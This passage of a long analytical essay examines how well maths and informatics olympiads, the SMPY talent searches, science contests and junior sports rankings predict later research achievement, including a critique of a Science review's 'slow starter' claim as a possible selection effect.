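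Biology is a reason to be careful with this explanation, because only 48% of its top scorers had doctorates and software jobs can hardly be the cause. Many may have become physicians. Agarwal and colleagues list the American law degree and the doctorate in public health among the degrees they counted as doctorates, but they don't mention the medical degree. They also recorded "no doctorate" for anyone whose profile they couldn't find. If informatics medallists are harder to trace online, some of the gap is an artefact of this method.

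Even if departures to industry explained the whole gap in doctorates, they would explain only part of the gap in prizes. If nearly all prizewinners have doctorates, a fall in the doctorate rate from 65% to 46% would lower the prize rate by about 30%. The IOI's prize rate is only a third of the IMO's for all medallists and a quarter for gold medallists, which is a much bigger shortfall. Industry could account for more of it if the ablest informatics contestants were the most likely to leave, or if many left after their doctorates. Both are plausible, but Agarwal and colleagues measured neither.

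### Why the figures rose in 2025

In the version of September 2025, Agarwal and colleagues report a much stronger link between medals and prizes.

| | November 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medallists' share of major prizes | 5% | 10% |
| Medallists compared with top-university graduates | 10 times as likely | 20 times as likely |
| IMO gold medallists who win a major prize | about 1 in 50 | 3 in 100 |
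| IMO gold medallists compared with MIT undergraduates | 40 times as likely | 60 times as likely |

Their abstract gives no reason for the change. It refers to the world's "most prestigious" science prizes, which suggests that they cut the list to the most famous awards. A shorter list could double the medallists' share if medallists were more common among the winners who remained. But removing prizes can't add winners, so it couldn't have raised the medallists' hit rate, and something else must have changed as well.

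In the 2024 draft, 1 in 50 gold medallists won a prize, 40 times the MIT rate, which implies an MIT rate of 1 in 2,000. The other figures, 3 in 100 and 60 times the MIT rate, also imply 1 in 2,000. The medallists' rate therefore rose by half, while the MIT rate did not change.

Dropping the youngest medallists from the calculation would have that effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't change the medallists' share of prizes, which doubled. Agarwal and colleagues may have made both changes, or swapped some prizes for others that medallists win more often. A better search for medallists among the winners could also have raised both figures.

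None of this is likely to change the ranking, since IMO gold was well ahead even in the draft. A fair estimate of the hit rate for IMO gold is 2% to 3% by the early 2020s, and the rate should rise as the younger medallists age. The new abstract contains no figure for the IOI, so it doesn't justify doubling the draft's estimate of 17 to match.

### The authors' interest in the answer

Agarwal and Gaule founded the Global Talent Fund, which supports young people gifted in mathematics and science. They also created the BIG scholarships, which help olympiad medallists attend leading universities, as they explain in IMF's *The Talent Equation* (2025). Global Talent Fund's *The NATIONS Program* describes the fund's small grants to organisations that find and train promising school students. *The "Missing Nobels"* has three authors, all of whom work with the fund, and Agarwal and colleagues issued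 the 2025 version of the olympiad study in the fund's working paper series.

The researchers run scholarships for medallists, so they have a reason to want olympiads to predict well. That doesn't make the findings wrong. Olympiad results and lists of prizewinners are public, so anyone can repeat the work, and the draft includes chemistry and biology results that don't support their case. But the size of the effect depends heavily on which prizes they chose to count and whom they compared medallists with. A replication by someone with no stake in the result would be more useful than a third version from them.

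Articles written for the public simplify these findings. In their IMF article, Agarwal and Gaule write that half of all Fields medallists had competed at the IMO. This is roughly true of medallists since 1994, but the prize began in 1936, before the IMO existed. The Center for Global Development's *Big Idea*, which argues for more investment in talented young people, applies the fifty-fold Fields Medal figure to all IMO gold medallists, not just those with PhDs in mathematics.

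### What a better study of informatics would need

In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that there had been little systematic work on whether olympiad performance predicts later achievement. They cite no study that follows informatics or physics contestants into research. Lee and colleagues, writing in the journal *Olympiads in Informatics*, track contestants from one IOI to the next but not into their careers. Deedy Das's count of medallists covers informatics and physics, but it records where people work, not how good their research is.

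The evidence gap is even wider for the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of university students solve programming problems. Agarwal and colleagues studied only contests for secondary-school students, so their figures don't cover it. ICPC contestants are older and closer to choosing a career, which might make their results a better guide to research. But they have already reached university, so range restriction would weaken any correlation, and a team result is harder to credit to one person.

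The draft's only evidence on the IOI is medal colour and ten awards. It has nothing like the link Agarwal and Gaule measured between individual IMO scores and later papers, so it is little help in choosing between two IOI medallists.

A better study is possible with public data. The IOI publishes its results, and most academic computer scientists publish papers, so researchers could count papers and citations for hundreds of contestants instead of a handful. They would have to include conference papers, since much of computer science never appears in a journal. They should also record software and employers, to cover contestants who never publish.

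## How well do other early tests of ability predict research?

A university-entrance exam taken at age 12 can identify children who are many times more likely than average to become scientists. It identifies many more future mathematicians than an olympiad does, but a smaller share of the children it identifies go into mathematics. Most of the evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The study has followed more than 5,000 people, some of them into their fifties.

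### A university exam for twelve-year-olds

*How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) traces the study to 1968, when Stanley met Joseph Bates, a bored 12-year-old who was teaching a programming language to graduate students. Stanley gave him the SAT, an American university-entrance exam normally taken at 16 to 18, and Bates scored well above the Johns Hopkins admission threshold. In March 1972 Stanley gave the maths part of the SAT to 450 bright children from the Baltimore area, and a surprising number beat the cutoffs of elite universities.

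A test meant for older students can separate very able children, who all score near the top of a test made for their own age. Few of the 12-year-olds had taken algebra, so they had to reason their way through problems that older students had practised. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) point out in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that by the end of secondary school most of these children score close to the maximum, and the SAT no longer separates the able from the exceptionally able. A near-perfect score at 17 is therefore much less informative than a high score at 12.

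Children who scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test could choose to take the SAT, and the study recruited from those who did well on it. The first cohort, from 1972–1974, has 2,188 people in the top 1% for their age, mostly from Maryland. The second has 778 in the top 0.5%, and the third, from 1980–1983, has 501 in the top 0.01%. Because taking the SAT was voluntary, the results describe children whose families and schools put them forward and leave out some who were equally able.

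Lubinski and Benbow, who took over the study from Stanley, report the degrees that each cohort had earned by age 33. These are the figures for boys:

| Cohort | Any doctorate | Doctorate in maths, engineering, computing or physical science | Doctorate in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 26% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Top 0.5% | 31% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Top 0.01%, with at least 700 of 800 in maths | 50% | 28.0% | 8.7% |

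The share in the first column, which includes law and medical degrees, only doubles from the first cohort to the third, while the share with doctorates in the mathematical and physical sciences rises fivefold and the share with maths doctorates about twentyfold. Girls earned doctorates about as often as boys, but much less often in these subjects (1.4% in the first cohort and 2.1% in the second). Only 24 girls qualified for the last row, too few for a useful percentage.

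Ability may not explain all of that rise. The third cohort was national and the first mostly local, and the two grew up about ten years apart, so the later children may have had better opportunities or stronger reasons to study computing. Comparing children within the same cohort avoids most of this problem.

### The top and bottom quarters of the top 1%

Lubinski, Benbow and their colleague Jonathan Wai made such a comparison. Within the first two cohorts, they compared the top quarter on the maths test, who averaged 620 points, with the bottom quarter, who averaged 455. More than twenty years after the test, the top quarter had earned more doctorates in science and mathematics. They also held more patents and had more often won tenure, a permanent academic post, at one of the fifty highest-ranked American universities.

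In a later version of this analysis, *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) adds together the maths and verbal scores of more than 2,300 people. The top quarter again led on doctorates, scientific publications, patents and income. About 13.2% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter and roughly 1% of American adults. The odds of holding a patent were about three times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter, even though everyone in both groups had been in the top 1% for ability.

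Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested whether high scorers did better only because they got better degrees. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, they divided 1,586 of the participants by their highest degree. Within each group (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people who had scored higher at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. So the early score helps predict these outcomes even when a person's highest degree is known.

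### Does ability stop mattering at some point?

Many people believe that ability matters only up to a threshold, often put at an IQ of 120, and that beyond it practice and character decide who succeeds. In a 2005 letter to *Science*, 79 academics and administrators made the related claim that there was little evidence that the very highest scorers on standardised tests go on to have better scientific careers, because too many other factors are involved.

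The quarter comparisons are strong evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120. The top 1% begins at about 137, so everyone in SMPY's first three cohorts is well above it. If ability above that level made no difference, the top and bottom quarters should have done equally well, but the top quarter did better.

Lubinski and Benbow often note that the top 1% covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, from an IQ of 137 to above 200. This is true of IQ points but misleading about people, because most of the top 1% are near the bottom of that range. On a bell curve, half of them would have IQs between about 137 and 141, and the rest would be spread thinly above that.

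The differences are also small compared with everything else that affects a career. About 87% of the top quarter had no patent. If the relation is roughly linear, patent rates of 13.2% and 4.8% imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between the score and holding a patent. Range restriction and the rarity of patents both lower this correlation, but a recruiter choosing between two children from the top 1% would still learn little from their scores. So although the letter was wrong about the evidence, it was right that many other things matter.

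One of those things is what people want from life. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) finds that ability predicts how much these people achieve, while the balance between their abilities predicts the field they achieve it in. Considering their interests as well makes predictions of career choice more accurate. Preferences about work and family often change between 25 and 35, when researchers also have to decide whether to stay in research, and no test at 12 can detect those later changes.

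The SAT also leaves out spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating objects mentally. SMPY gave spatial tests to 563 of its second group in the 1970s. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Lubinski and Benbow tested how well the early scores sorted those 160 people into four kinds of achievement (patents, science, medicine, and the humanities and social sciences). Maths and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation, and spatial scores for another 7.5%. Because everyone in the analysis already had a patent or publication, it can't show who would produce one. Clynes nevertheless presents nearly the same percentages as if they explained how many patents and papers people produced.

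### One in ten thousand

SMPY's third cohort is its closest to olympiad medallists in rarity. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 380 members of the cohort at an average age of 33.6. It compared them with 586 people who were first- or second-year graduate students in 1992 at leading American departments of engineering, mathematics and physical science.

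About 52% of the early high scorers had a doctorate, compared with 78% of the former graduate students. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share who held tenure-track posts at top-fifty universities. On that measure, one test score from before the age of 13 did about as well as admission to an elite graduate programme at 24.

But posts in every subject counted, so the study treated a law professor who had qualified through the verbal test as a success, just like a physicist. The researchers also built a broader measure, which people met by holding a medical degree, earning at least $100,000 a year or having a top-fifty academic post. 43% of the high scorers met it, against 30% of the comparison group. Few people who start a doctorate in engineering become physicians, so this measure favours the high scorers.

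Patents are closer to technical research, and 26.6% of the graduate students had one, compared with 14.5% of the high scorers. The true gap is wider, because women held fewer patents in both groups and made up half of the graduate students, by design, but only a quarter of the high scorers. With the same mix of men and women as the high scorers, about 29% of the graduate students would have had a patent, twice the high scorers' rate. Among high scorers who had qualified in mathematics, the rate was 19%.

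This study is the source of the often-repeated claim that such children earn doctorates at fifty times the normal rate. Clynes says PhDs, but Lubinski and colleagues also counted law and medical degrees. The multiple also depends on a base rate of 1% for the general population. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed up 320 members of the same cohort at age 38. Vanderbilt University (2014) reports that 44% of them had doctorates and gives a base rate of 2%, which makes the multiple 22. Most of the drop from fifty comes from the different base rate.

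### The Duke children

SMPY might have been a special case, since Stanley and his students took a personal interest in the children. Duke University ran a separate talent search, and researchers followed 259 of its participants who had also scored at the 1-in-10,000 level. Lubinski and Benbow set the two groups side by side in their 2021 review:

| By about age 40 | SMPY (320 people) | Duke (259 people) |
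|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% |
| Doctorate from a top-ten university | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one refereed publication | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% |

The Duke group did somewhat worse on everything except publications, but still far better than the general population. The gap in publications is too large to be due to chance. The two teams may have counted publications differently, or more of the Duke group may have gone into fields such as medicine, where many people publish. Lubinski and Benbow also worked on the Duke follow-up, so although it studied new people, it was not independent of the original researchers.

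Across both groups, about 6% had tenure at a research-intensive university. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed 1,650 people from the first two cohorts, the top 1%, for about four decades, and 4.1% of them had earned tenure at a major research university. This top 1% group was older and had at least ten more years to earn tenure, so the real difference is probably larger. Even so, people with scores a hundred times rarer were nowhere near a hundred times as likely to have a research career.

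The 1,650 had also published 7,572 refereed articles, secured 681 patents and received $358 million in grants. The grants paid for research but don't show that any good came of it.

### Did the test predict success, or did the help produce it?

Both talent searches helped the children they found. About 95% of SMPY's 1-in-10,000 group had some form of accelerated schooling, such as skipping a grade, so SMPY did not observe what such children would do without help. The writer Erik Hoel raised this objection, according to a reader's comment on *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, a blog post by the psychologist Stewart-Williams.

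This is a fair objection to calling the results a pure test of early ability. Clynes reports that children who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than similarly able children who didn't, and more than twice as likely to earn a PhD in science or mathematics. The skipping wasn't random, so the children who skipped may have been keener. But even if the help doubled everyone's chances, the lift of 22 for doctorates would fall to 11, which is still large.

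It is harder to tell how much the objection affects the comparisons between quarters, because children in the top quarter probably had both more ability and more help, and the published results don't separate the effects of the two.

Older studies suggest that much depends on opportunity. Lubinski and colleagues give doctorate rates for three groups of American children in roughly the top 1% of ability, whom researchers began following in 1920, 1960 and the 1970s. The rates were 27%, 30% and 28% for men, and 4%, 5% and 24% for women. Girls in 1920 presumably had as much ability relative to their classmates as girls in the 1970s, but doctorates became more accessible to women in between. The share of high scorers who earn doctorates in one generation may therefore not hold for the next.

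### The two laureates Terman turned away

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, ran the 1920 study, which selected 1,528 Californian children with high IQs and followed them for life. None of them won a Nobel Prize. The study is best known for rejecting two boys who later did. William Shockley, who shared the prize as a co-inventor of the transistor, missed the cutoff with an IQ of 129, according to Clynes. Luis Alvarez, who won the prize in physics, also fell short.

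This story, which people often tell to show that intelligence tests can't find genius, is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that Terman's test was excellent, and that children in the top 1% were fifty times as likely as the average child to win a Nobel Prize. That group would include half of all future laureates (50 × 1%), and the test would miss the other half. If the pool contained two future laureates, the test would miss both a quarter of the time.

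It also isn't surprising that the admitted children won no Nobel Prizes. If one child in 200,000 wins one (an invented but generous figure) and the admitted children were fifty times as likely to win, the expected number of laureates among all 1,528 would be 0.4, and the most likely number would be zero. Shockley's IQ of 129 puts him in about the top 3%, so his case does little to show that ability was irrelevant.

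The story does show that a cutoff on one test excludes some outstanding people. Terman's test was heavily verbal, and both boys became physicists. Stanley suspected that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified them, which is one reason he chose the maths SAT. Lubinski and Benbow write that such a test would undoubtedly have identified both. That seems likely, but neither boy took one at 12. Lubinski and Benbow also estimate that modern talent searches miss about half of the children in the top 1% for spatial ability.

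### Test scores and inventing in whole populations

SMPY included only people in the top few percent, so it provides little evidence about anyone else. Economists have filled part of the gap by linking ordinary people's test scores to patent records.

Finland tests nearly all of its young men when they report for military service. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) matched those scores to patents and family background. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even after accounting for their parents' income and education. The link also held between brothers close in age, who share most of their upbringing. Test scores predicted becoming an inventor more strongly than becoming a doctor or a lawyer.

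In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) used maths scores from the third grade, when children are about eight or nine, for pupils in New York City's public schools. The children with the best scores were the most likely to hold patents as adults. But scores accounted for less than a third of the gap in inventing between children from richer and poorer families. Children with the same excellent score can therefore have quite different chances of becoming inventors, and exposure to inventors while growing up seems to be one reason.

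Both studies use patents, which measure success in engineering much better than in mathematics or theoretical computer science, where good work rarely leads to one. The studies are useful mainly as a check on SMPY's general finding in groups that weren't selected for talent. They don't show how often high scorers go on to succeed in research.

### Judging teenagers by their research

It seems natural to look for future researchers by asking teenagers to do research, as the American Science Talent Search has done since 1942. Students in their last year of school submit their own research projects, and judges choose 40 finalists. Paul Cohen, a finalist in 1950, and David Mumford, a finalist in 1953, later won Fields Medals. The organisers count more than a dozen Nobel laureates among the contest's alumni.

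This list doesn't give a hit rate, because the alumni include semi-finalists as well as finalists and it is unclear how many people to divide by. Of the roughly 760 finalists up to 1960, at least two won the Fields Medal, or about 0.3%, compared with 1.8% of IMO gold medallists from 1981–2000. The comparison is unfair to the talent search because most of its finalists were biologists, chemists or physicists, who had no chance at a mathematics prize.

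In its early decades, the Science Talent Search gave its judges scores from a science aptitude exam as well as projects, so the laureates among its alumni don't show that projects predict research success better than tests. Projects are also an imperfect measure of ability, because a student with a parent in a university laboratory can produce far more polished work than an equally able student without one, and judges can't easily tell how much of the thinking was the student's.

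The Research Science Institute, a summer programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives several dozen students a few weeks of research with a mentor. It is well known among people who recruit young scientists. It chooses students before they do this research, mainly on school records, essays, recommendations and test scores, so its alumni's success is mostly evidence of how well those criteria predict success, combined with any effect of the programme itself.

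A student's research project could still better predict the skills a timed test leaves out, such as choosing a question and sticking with it for months. Testing this would require following students who had both a test score and an independently judged project, which no published study seems to have done.

### Which signal finds more researchers?

The fairest available comparison between early tests and olympiads uses doctorates in mathematics. About 8.7% of boys who scored 700 or more on the SAT's maths section before age 13 had earned one by 33, compared with 22% of IMO contestants and about 38% of IMO gold medallists. The comparison is inexact because the contestants came from many countries and had more years to finish, but those differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

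Interest probably explains much of the difference. The SAT takes one morning, while reaching the IMO takes years of voluntary mathematics, so the contestants had already shown that they liked the subject. Many of the SAT scorers were just as able but preferred medicine, law or business, which makes the test less useful for finding future mathematicians.

The early test identifies many more future maths PhDs. About 3.5 million children were born each year in the United States around 1970, so one in 10,000 of them is 350 children a year. If 8% of those earned maths doctorates, as SMPY's boys and girls did overall, that would be 28 people. The six members of the American IMO team would include about two, even at the gold medallists' rate. However, a recruiter would have to approach all 350 children to find the 28.

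The order may reverse for the very highest achievements. By 2006 Lubinski and Benbow had reported one Fields medallist among SMPY's participants, compared with seven among roughly 380 IMO gold medallists from 1981–2000. SMPY's one medallist, Terence Tao, is also among the seven.

That overlap makes it hard to say how much a medal adds to an early test score as a predictor of research success. Most gold medallists would probably have scored extremely well on the maths SAT at 12, but nobody seems to have matched olympiad results to talent-search scores and then followed the same people into research. If a medal adds little, a recruiter could use the cheaper test and reach many more children. If it adds a lot, training, interest and skill at hard problems contribute something the SAT can't measure, and the case for recruiting from the contests is stronger.

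## Are early stars and later top performers mostly different people?

Yes, in the fields researchers have checked, most leading adults were not among the best of their age group when young. But the early stars still had a far better chance than everyone else of reaching the top. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the widest survey of the evidence. It reviews 19 datasets and 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, chess, music and other fields.

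The review claims that early stars and later stars are about 90% different people. It also claims that the very best adults progressed more slowly when young than the adults just below them, and practised more widely, in other sports or other subjects. The evidence for these claims is much better in sport than in science.

### What "90% different" measures

The 90% figure combines two rates. In sport, 18% of the juniors who competed at international level went on to compete at that level as adults (the hit rate), and 28% of the adults who competed at that level had done so as juniors (the coverage).

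Take 100 junior internationals. Eighteen of them succeed as adults, and if those 18 are 28% of the adult internationals, there must be about 64 adult internationals. The two groups together contain 100 + 64 − 18 = 146 people. Only 18 of the 146 belong to both groups, which is 12%, so the other 88% were stars at one age and not the other. With *p* for the hit rate and *r* for the coverage, the general formula is

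overlap = 1 / (1/*p* + 1/*r* − 1).

Güllich and colleagues give a longer version, *p* / (1 + *p*(1 − *r*)/*r*), which reduces to this one if you divide the top and bottom by *p*. They report 13% for sport instead of 12%, a difference that rounding can explain. For example, unrounded rates of 18.4% and 28.4% would give 12.6%, which rounds to 13%.

The same four researchers had published a lower figure two years earlier in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors are Two Disparate Populations* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2023), which pooled studies of 38,383 junior and 22,961 senior athletes. For internationals in the under-17 and under-18 age groups, the hit rate was 10.8% and the coverage 18%, giving an overlap of 7.2%. These are averages over very different sports and levels. In individual studies, hit rates ranged from 0% to 68% and coverage from 2%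 to 100%.

Some of the difference between the groups is unavoidable, because there isn't room for every junior star at the top of the adult sport. According to the 2023 study, a senior championship can include finalists from as many as 30 earlier junior championships, all competing for the same few medals. Other junior stars leave because they are injured or their interests change, and a junior champion who gives up sport to study medicine counts as a failed prediction.

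### How good a signal can be when 90% are different

An 18% hit rate is high compared with the base rate. Using seven samples with about 1.8 million athletes in total, Güllich and colleagues report that junior internationals are 49 times as likely as other athletes to become senior internationals. The 49 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. With a hit rate of 18%, it implies that about 0.44% of the other athletes succeed, so the lift is about 41.

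Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes are junior internationals. About 180 of them will reach international level as adults, along with about 440 of the other 99,000. Junior internationals then make up 29% of the adult internationals, close to the reported 28%. Most adult internationals come from the larger group because it is 99 times as big.

The review reports that the top 1% of children on ability tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. That figure would be at least 80% even if test scores predicted earnings perfectly, because the top 1% of children could fill only a fifth of the places in the top 5%.

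We can calculate the share of early stars who became top performers from the sizes of the two groups and their overlap. Graduates of Britain's most elite schools are about 1% of the population and, according to the review, 92% different from the top 5% of earners, meaning that 8% of the people in at least one of the groups are in both. If a share *x* of the population is in both groups, then *x* / (1% + 5% − *x*) = 8%, so *x* is 0.44%. Dividing this by 1% shows that about 44% of the graduates became top earners. The table applies the same calculation to all three of the review's comparisons with earnings.

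| Early group | Reported as different from top 5% of earners | Smallest possible difference | Implied hit rate | Lift over the 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% on childhood ability tests | 99% | 80% | about 6% | about 1.2 |
| Graduates of elite British schools (about 1% of people) | 92% | 80% | about 44% | about 9 |
| Graduates of elite American universities (about 5% of people) | 85% | 0% | about 26% | about 5 |

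Members of the group described as "92% different" were therefore nine times as likely as average to become top earners. We can't tell from the school and university figures how much the education itself contributed, because rich families are overrepresented at both.

The first row suggests a weak link between childhood ability and pay. But the overlap is published only as a whole number, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 3% to 9%, and the calculation combines a sample of 2,329 gifted people with population data from another source. Pay in the mid-30s is also a bad measure of research success, since many able people that age have modestly paid academic jobs. *Rethinking the Origins of Greatness*, in the psychologist's newsletter Beautiful Minds, is otherwise enthusiastic about the review but calls these stand-ins for achievement "dubious".

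### The evidence on scientists

The review's claim about slow starters comes from comparing the very best adults with others who were merely excellent. These are the main comparisons:

| Field | The very best | The next best | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | 330 Nobel laureates | 1,595 nominees who never won | Citation rankings over the 28 years before the prize or nomination |
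| Science in Germany | 45 Nobel laureates | 307 winners of the top national science award | Student scholarships, age at first full professorship, work in other fields |
| Science | 510 Nobel laureates | 2,900 scientists honoured by Britain's Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences | Other professions and hobbies |
| Sport | 508 world-class athletes | 420 national-class athletes | Results from age 14 to 22 |
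| Chess | 15 players ranked in the world's top 3 | 9 players ranked 4th to 10th | Ratings at 14 and at their peak, age at earning the grandmaster title |

None of the science comparisons measures school performance. The citation record in the first row starts at age 30 for a scientist who won the Nobel Prize at 58. Early in that record, future laureates ranked lower than nominees who never won. Güllich and colleagues took these data from another study's chart and redrew them in arbitrary units, so the size of the gap is unclear.

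In the German comparison, future Nobel laureates were less likely than winners of the national award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become professors. The difference in time to professorship was 0.41 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen laureate would have taken longer than a randomly chosen national award winner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. With only 45 laureates, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. If the national award tends to go to younger people than the Nobel Prize does, its winners would have had faster careers for that reason alone.

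The review also includes 20,040 scientists from a study of "hot streaks", periods when someone produces several high-impact works close together. Scientists tended to work on a variety of topics before a hot streak and then concentrate on one. This finding doesn't help anyone decide which teenagers to support, though it may be useful to working researchers.

In mathematics, where we do have teenage results, early stars are more overrepresented at the very top than just below it. IMO medallists' lead over other mathematicians is much larger for Fields Medals than for papers. The review claims that the opposite pattern is widespread and possibly universal, but mathematics seems to be an exception.

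### Athletes and chess players

The evidence on athletes is far stronger. Besides the 508 world-class athletes in the table, the review draws on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) covering 7,365 athletes. World-class adults had started their main sport later than national-class adults, practised it less when young and were older when they reached their first big championships. The gap in early progress was 0.43 standard deviations, about the same as for the German scientists but based on many more people.

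Some of the reasons are specific to sport. According to the 2023 study, children who reach puberty early, or who are born early in their age group's year, have a physical advantage that fades or even reverses by adulthood. A 14-year-old who wins races because he is tall for his age loses that advantage when his rivals grow. Mathematics has no close equivalent, although being a few months older or starting lessons sooner may help there too.

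The chess result depends on 24 players. Those who reached the world's top 3 peaked 48 points above those ranked 4th to 10th on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. At age 14, they had been 62 points below them. A player with a 62-point advantage is expected to score about 59% of the points in a match, so the gap at 14 was modest. The top-3 group was also slower to earn the grandmaster title, by 0.56 standard deviations, but with so few players the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.4, so there may be no difference.

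The review describes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as less remarkable when young. A reader of the blog The Common Reader objected that Anand was India's adult champion at 16, the world junior champion at 17 and a grandmaster at 18. Those results make him an early star by ordinary standards. Anand also turned 14 in 1983, when young players had neither strong chess computers nor online opponents, so any gap between his rating at that age and the ratings of players born twenty years later partly reflects the difference in era.

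Güllich and colleagues found no significant differences among the effects in sport, science and chess, and they take this as a sign of a common pattern. But with 24 chess players and 45 German laureates, a test would often miss even a large difference between fields.

### How selection can reverse a correlation

The most serious criticism of the review is that its slow-starter finding may be a selection effect. Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Of these, 100 are good at both contests and the other skills the job needs, 100 only at contests, 100 only at the other skills, and 100 at neither. Among the applicants, contest skill is unrelated to the other skills.

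The company hires everyone except the 100 applicants who are good at neither contests nor the rest of the job. Half of the 200 employees with high contest skill are good at the rest of the job. All 100 employees with low contest skill are good at it, because otherwise they wouldn't have been hired. The correlation between the two skills was zero among the applicants, but it is −0.5 among the employees. A manager who saw only the employees might stop hiring contest winners, and would then turn away the 100 people who are good at both.

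Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox or collider bias. A collider is something, such as being hired, that depends on both of the traits being compared. The effect can also occur when people don't fall into neat groups. *Berksons paradox* (2015) gives the example of a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and, separately, on jobs, and admits those whose total is at least 150. If the two scores are independent and evenly spread among applicants, their correlation among admitted students is again −0.5.

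Selection does not always produce a negative correlation. A simulation in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015) starts with a slight positive correlation between contest skill and the qualities that matter at work. When the simulated company weighs everything correctly, the correlation among the people it hires is still positive, at almost 0.2. It turns negative when the company gives contest skill too much weight, because some people are hired for contest skill alone.

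### What Peter Norvig said about contest winners

That simulation was a response to a remark by Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who was a research director at Google. *Berksons paradox* quotes a talk about machine learning in which he called winning a programming contest "a negative factor" in how well people did at work. He suggested that winners were used to producing solutions quickly and moving on, while the job rewarded people who took their time and got things right. People still cite the remark as evidence against hiring from contests.

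Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's Code Jam contest, wrote in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) that a Google team built a model in the mid-2000s to predict which employees would perform well. The model gave a negative score to having taken part in programming contests. According to Furrow, it recorded only participation, so someone who had won a major international contest got the same label as someone who had lost an easy regional one. The result therefore doesn't show how winners in particular performed.

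The score was also hard to interpret on its own. When features in a model overlap, one can receive a negative score merely to correct for another that is too high. In Furrow's example, from a model that predicted ad clicks, a click was apparently less likely when the user and the advertiser were both in Germany. A separate feature for German users seeing German words might already have raised the prediction too much.

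Furrow also thinks that Google gave contests too much weight when hiring, which would create the selection effect in the simulation. He cites his own case: he got an internship after a single phone interview, with a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience. He also reports, as hearsay, that senior engineers heavily criticised the study and that Google soon dropped it.

Norvig later withdrew the claim. He wrote that the correlation appeared in a small early dataset and disappeared when Google collected more data. He concluded that anyone who looks at many rare events will find some accidental correlations and can then make up a story to explain them. The explanations about hasty programmers and about hiring may both be stories of this kind. Google's data provide no good evidence that contest winners make worse or better employees.

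Another of Norvig's observations, which *Interviewing* (2010) quotes from a book of conversations with programmers, is a clearer example of selection. Google's interviewers scored candidates from one to four, and Norvig said that getting a one, the worst score, in one interview was a good sign of later success. Peter Seibel, who was interviewing Norvig, began to point out that such a candidate must have done well on something else. Google was unlikely to hire anyone with a one unless another interviewer had been unusually impressed.

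### Does selection explain the slow starters?

Critics made the same argument about the *Science* review within days. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review was "conditioning on a collider", and remarked that short players do well in American professional basketball. Short players need exceptional skill to get into the league at all. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argued that early and adult performance can be positively related in the population and still negatively related among the elite. He called the negative relationship "the mechanical consequence of selection".

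I think this is probably right for at least some of the data, but the argument needs another step. The simple version assumes that people entered the sample because of either their early or their adult performance. In the comparisons behind the slow-starter claim, researchers instead chose people by their adult achievements and then looked back at their early performance. If early and adult performance both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, choosing people by adult performance alone weakens the correlation but can't make it negative.

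Even when early stars are more likely to reach the top, early and later performance can be negatively correlated among the people who remain in a field, if early performance affects who remains. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 young athletes are early stars, and they are five times as likely as the others to become world-class. The early stars get coaching and places in academies, so they stay. The others stay if they are good enough to become world-class, but nine in ten of those who would have become only national-class give up.

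| | Early stars | Others | Share who were early stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-class adults | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| National-class adults if nobody gives up | 150 | 900 | 14% |
| National-class adults after the others give up | 150 | 90 | 63% |

Among the adults who remain, 36% of the world-class group and 63% of the national-class group were early stars. This comparison makes doing well early appear to hold people back, even though it made them five times as likely to reach the top.

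Something similar could happen with scientists. The Nobel Prize is given for discoveries, but people may become nominees through either a long, distinguished career or one great discovery. A nominee with an ordinary early record probably made an exceptional discovery later, and so would have a better chance of winning than the average nominee.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on research into expertise, tests the general idea with simulations and with records that follow chess players and athletes over time. It finds that selection alone can make a useful early predictor look weak or harmful among the elite. The size of this effect depends on who stays in the sample and how narrowly researchers define "elite". The preprint does not dispute that the correlations exist in the selected groups, but it does dispute that they can explain how people become excellent.

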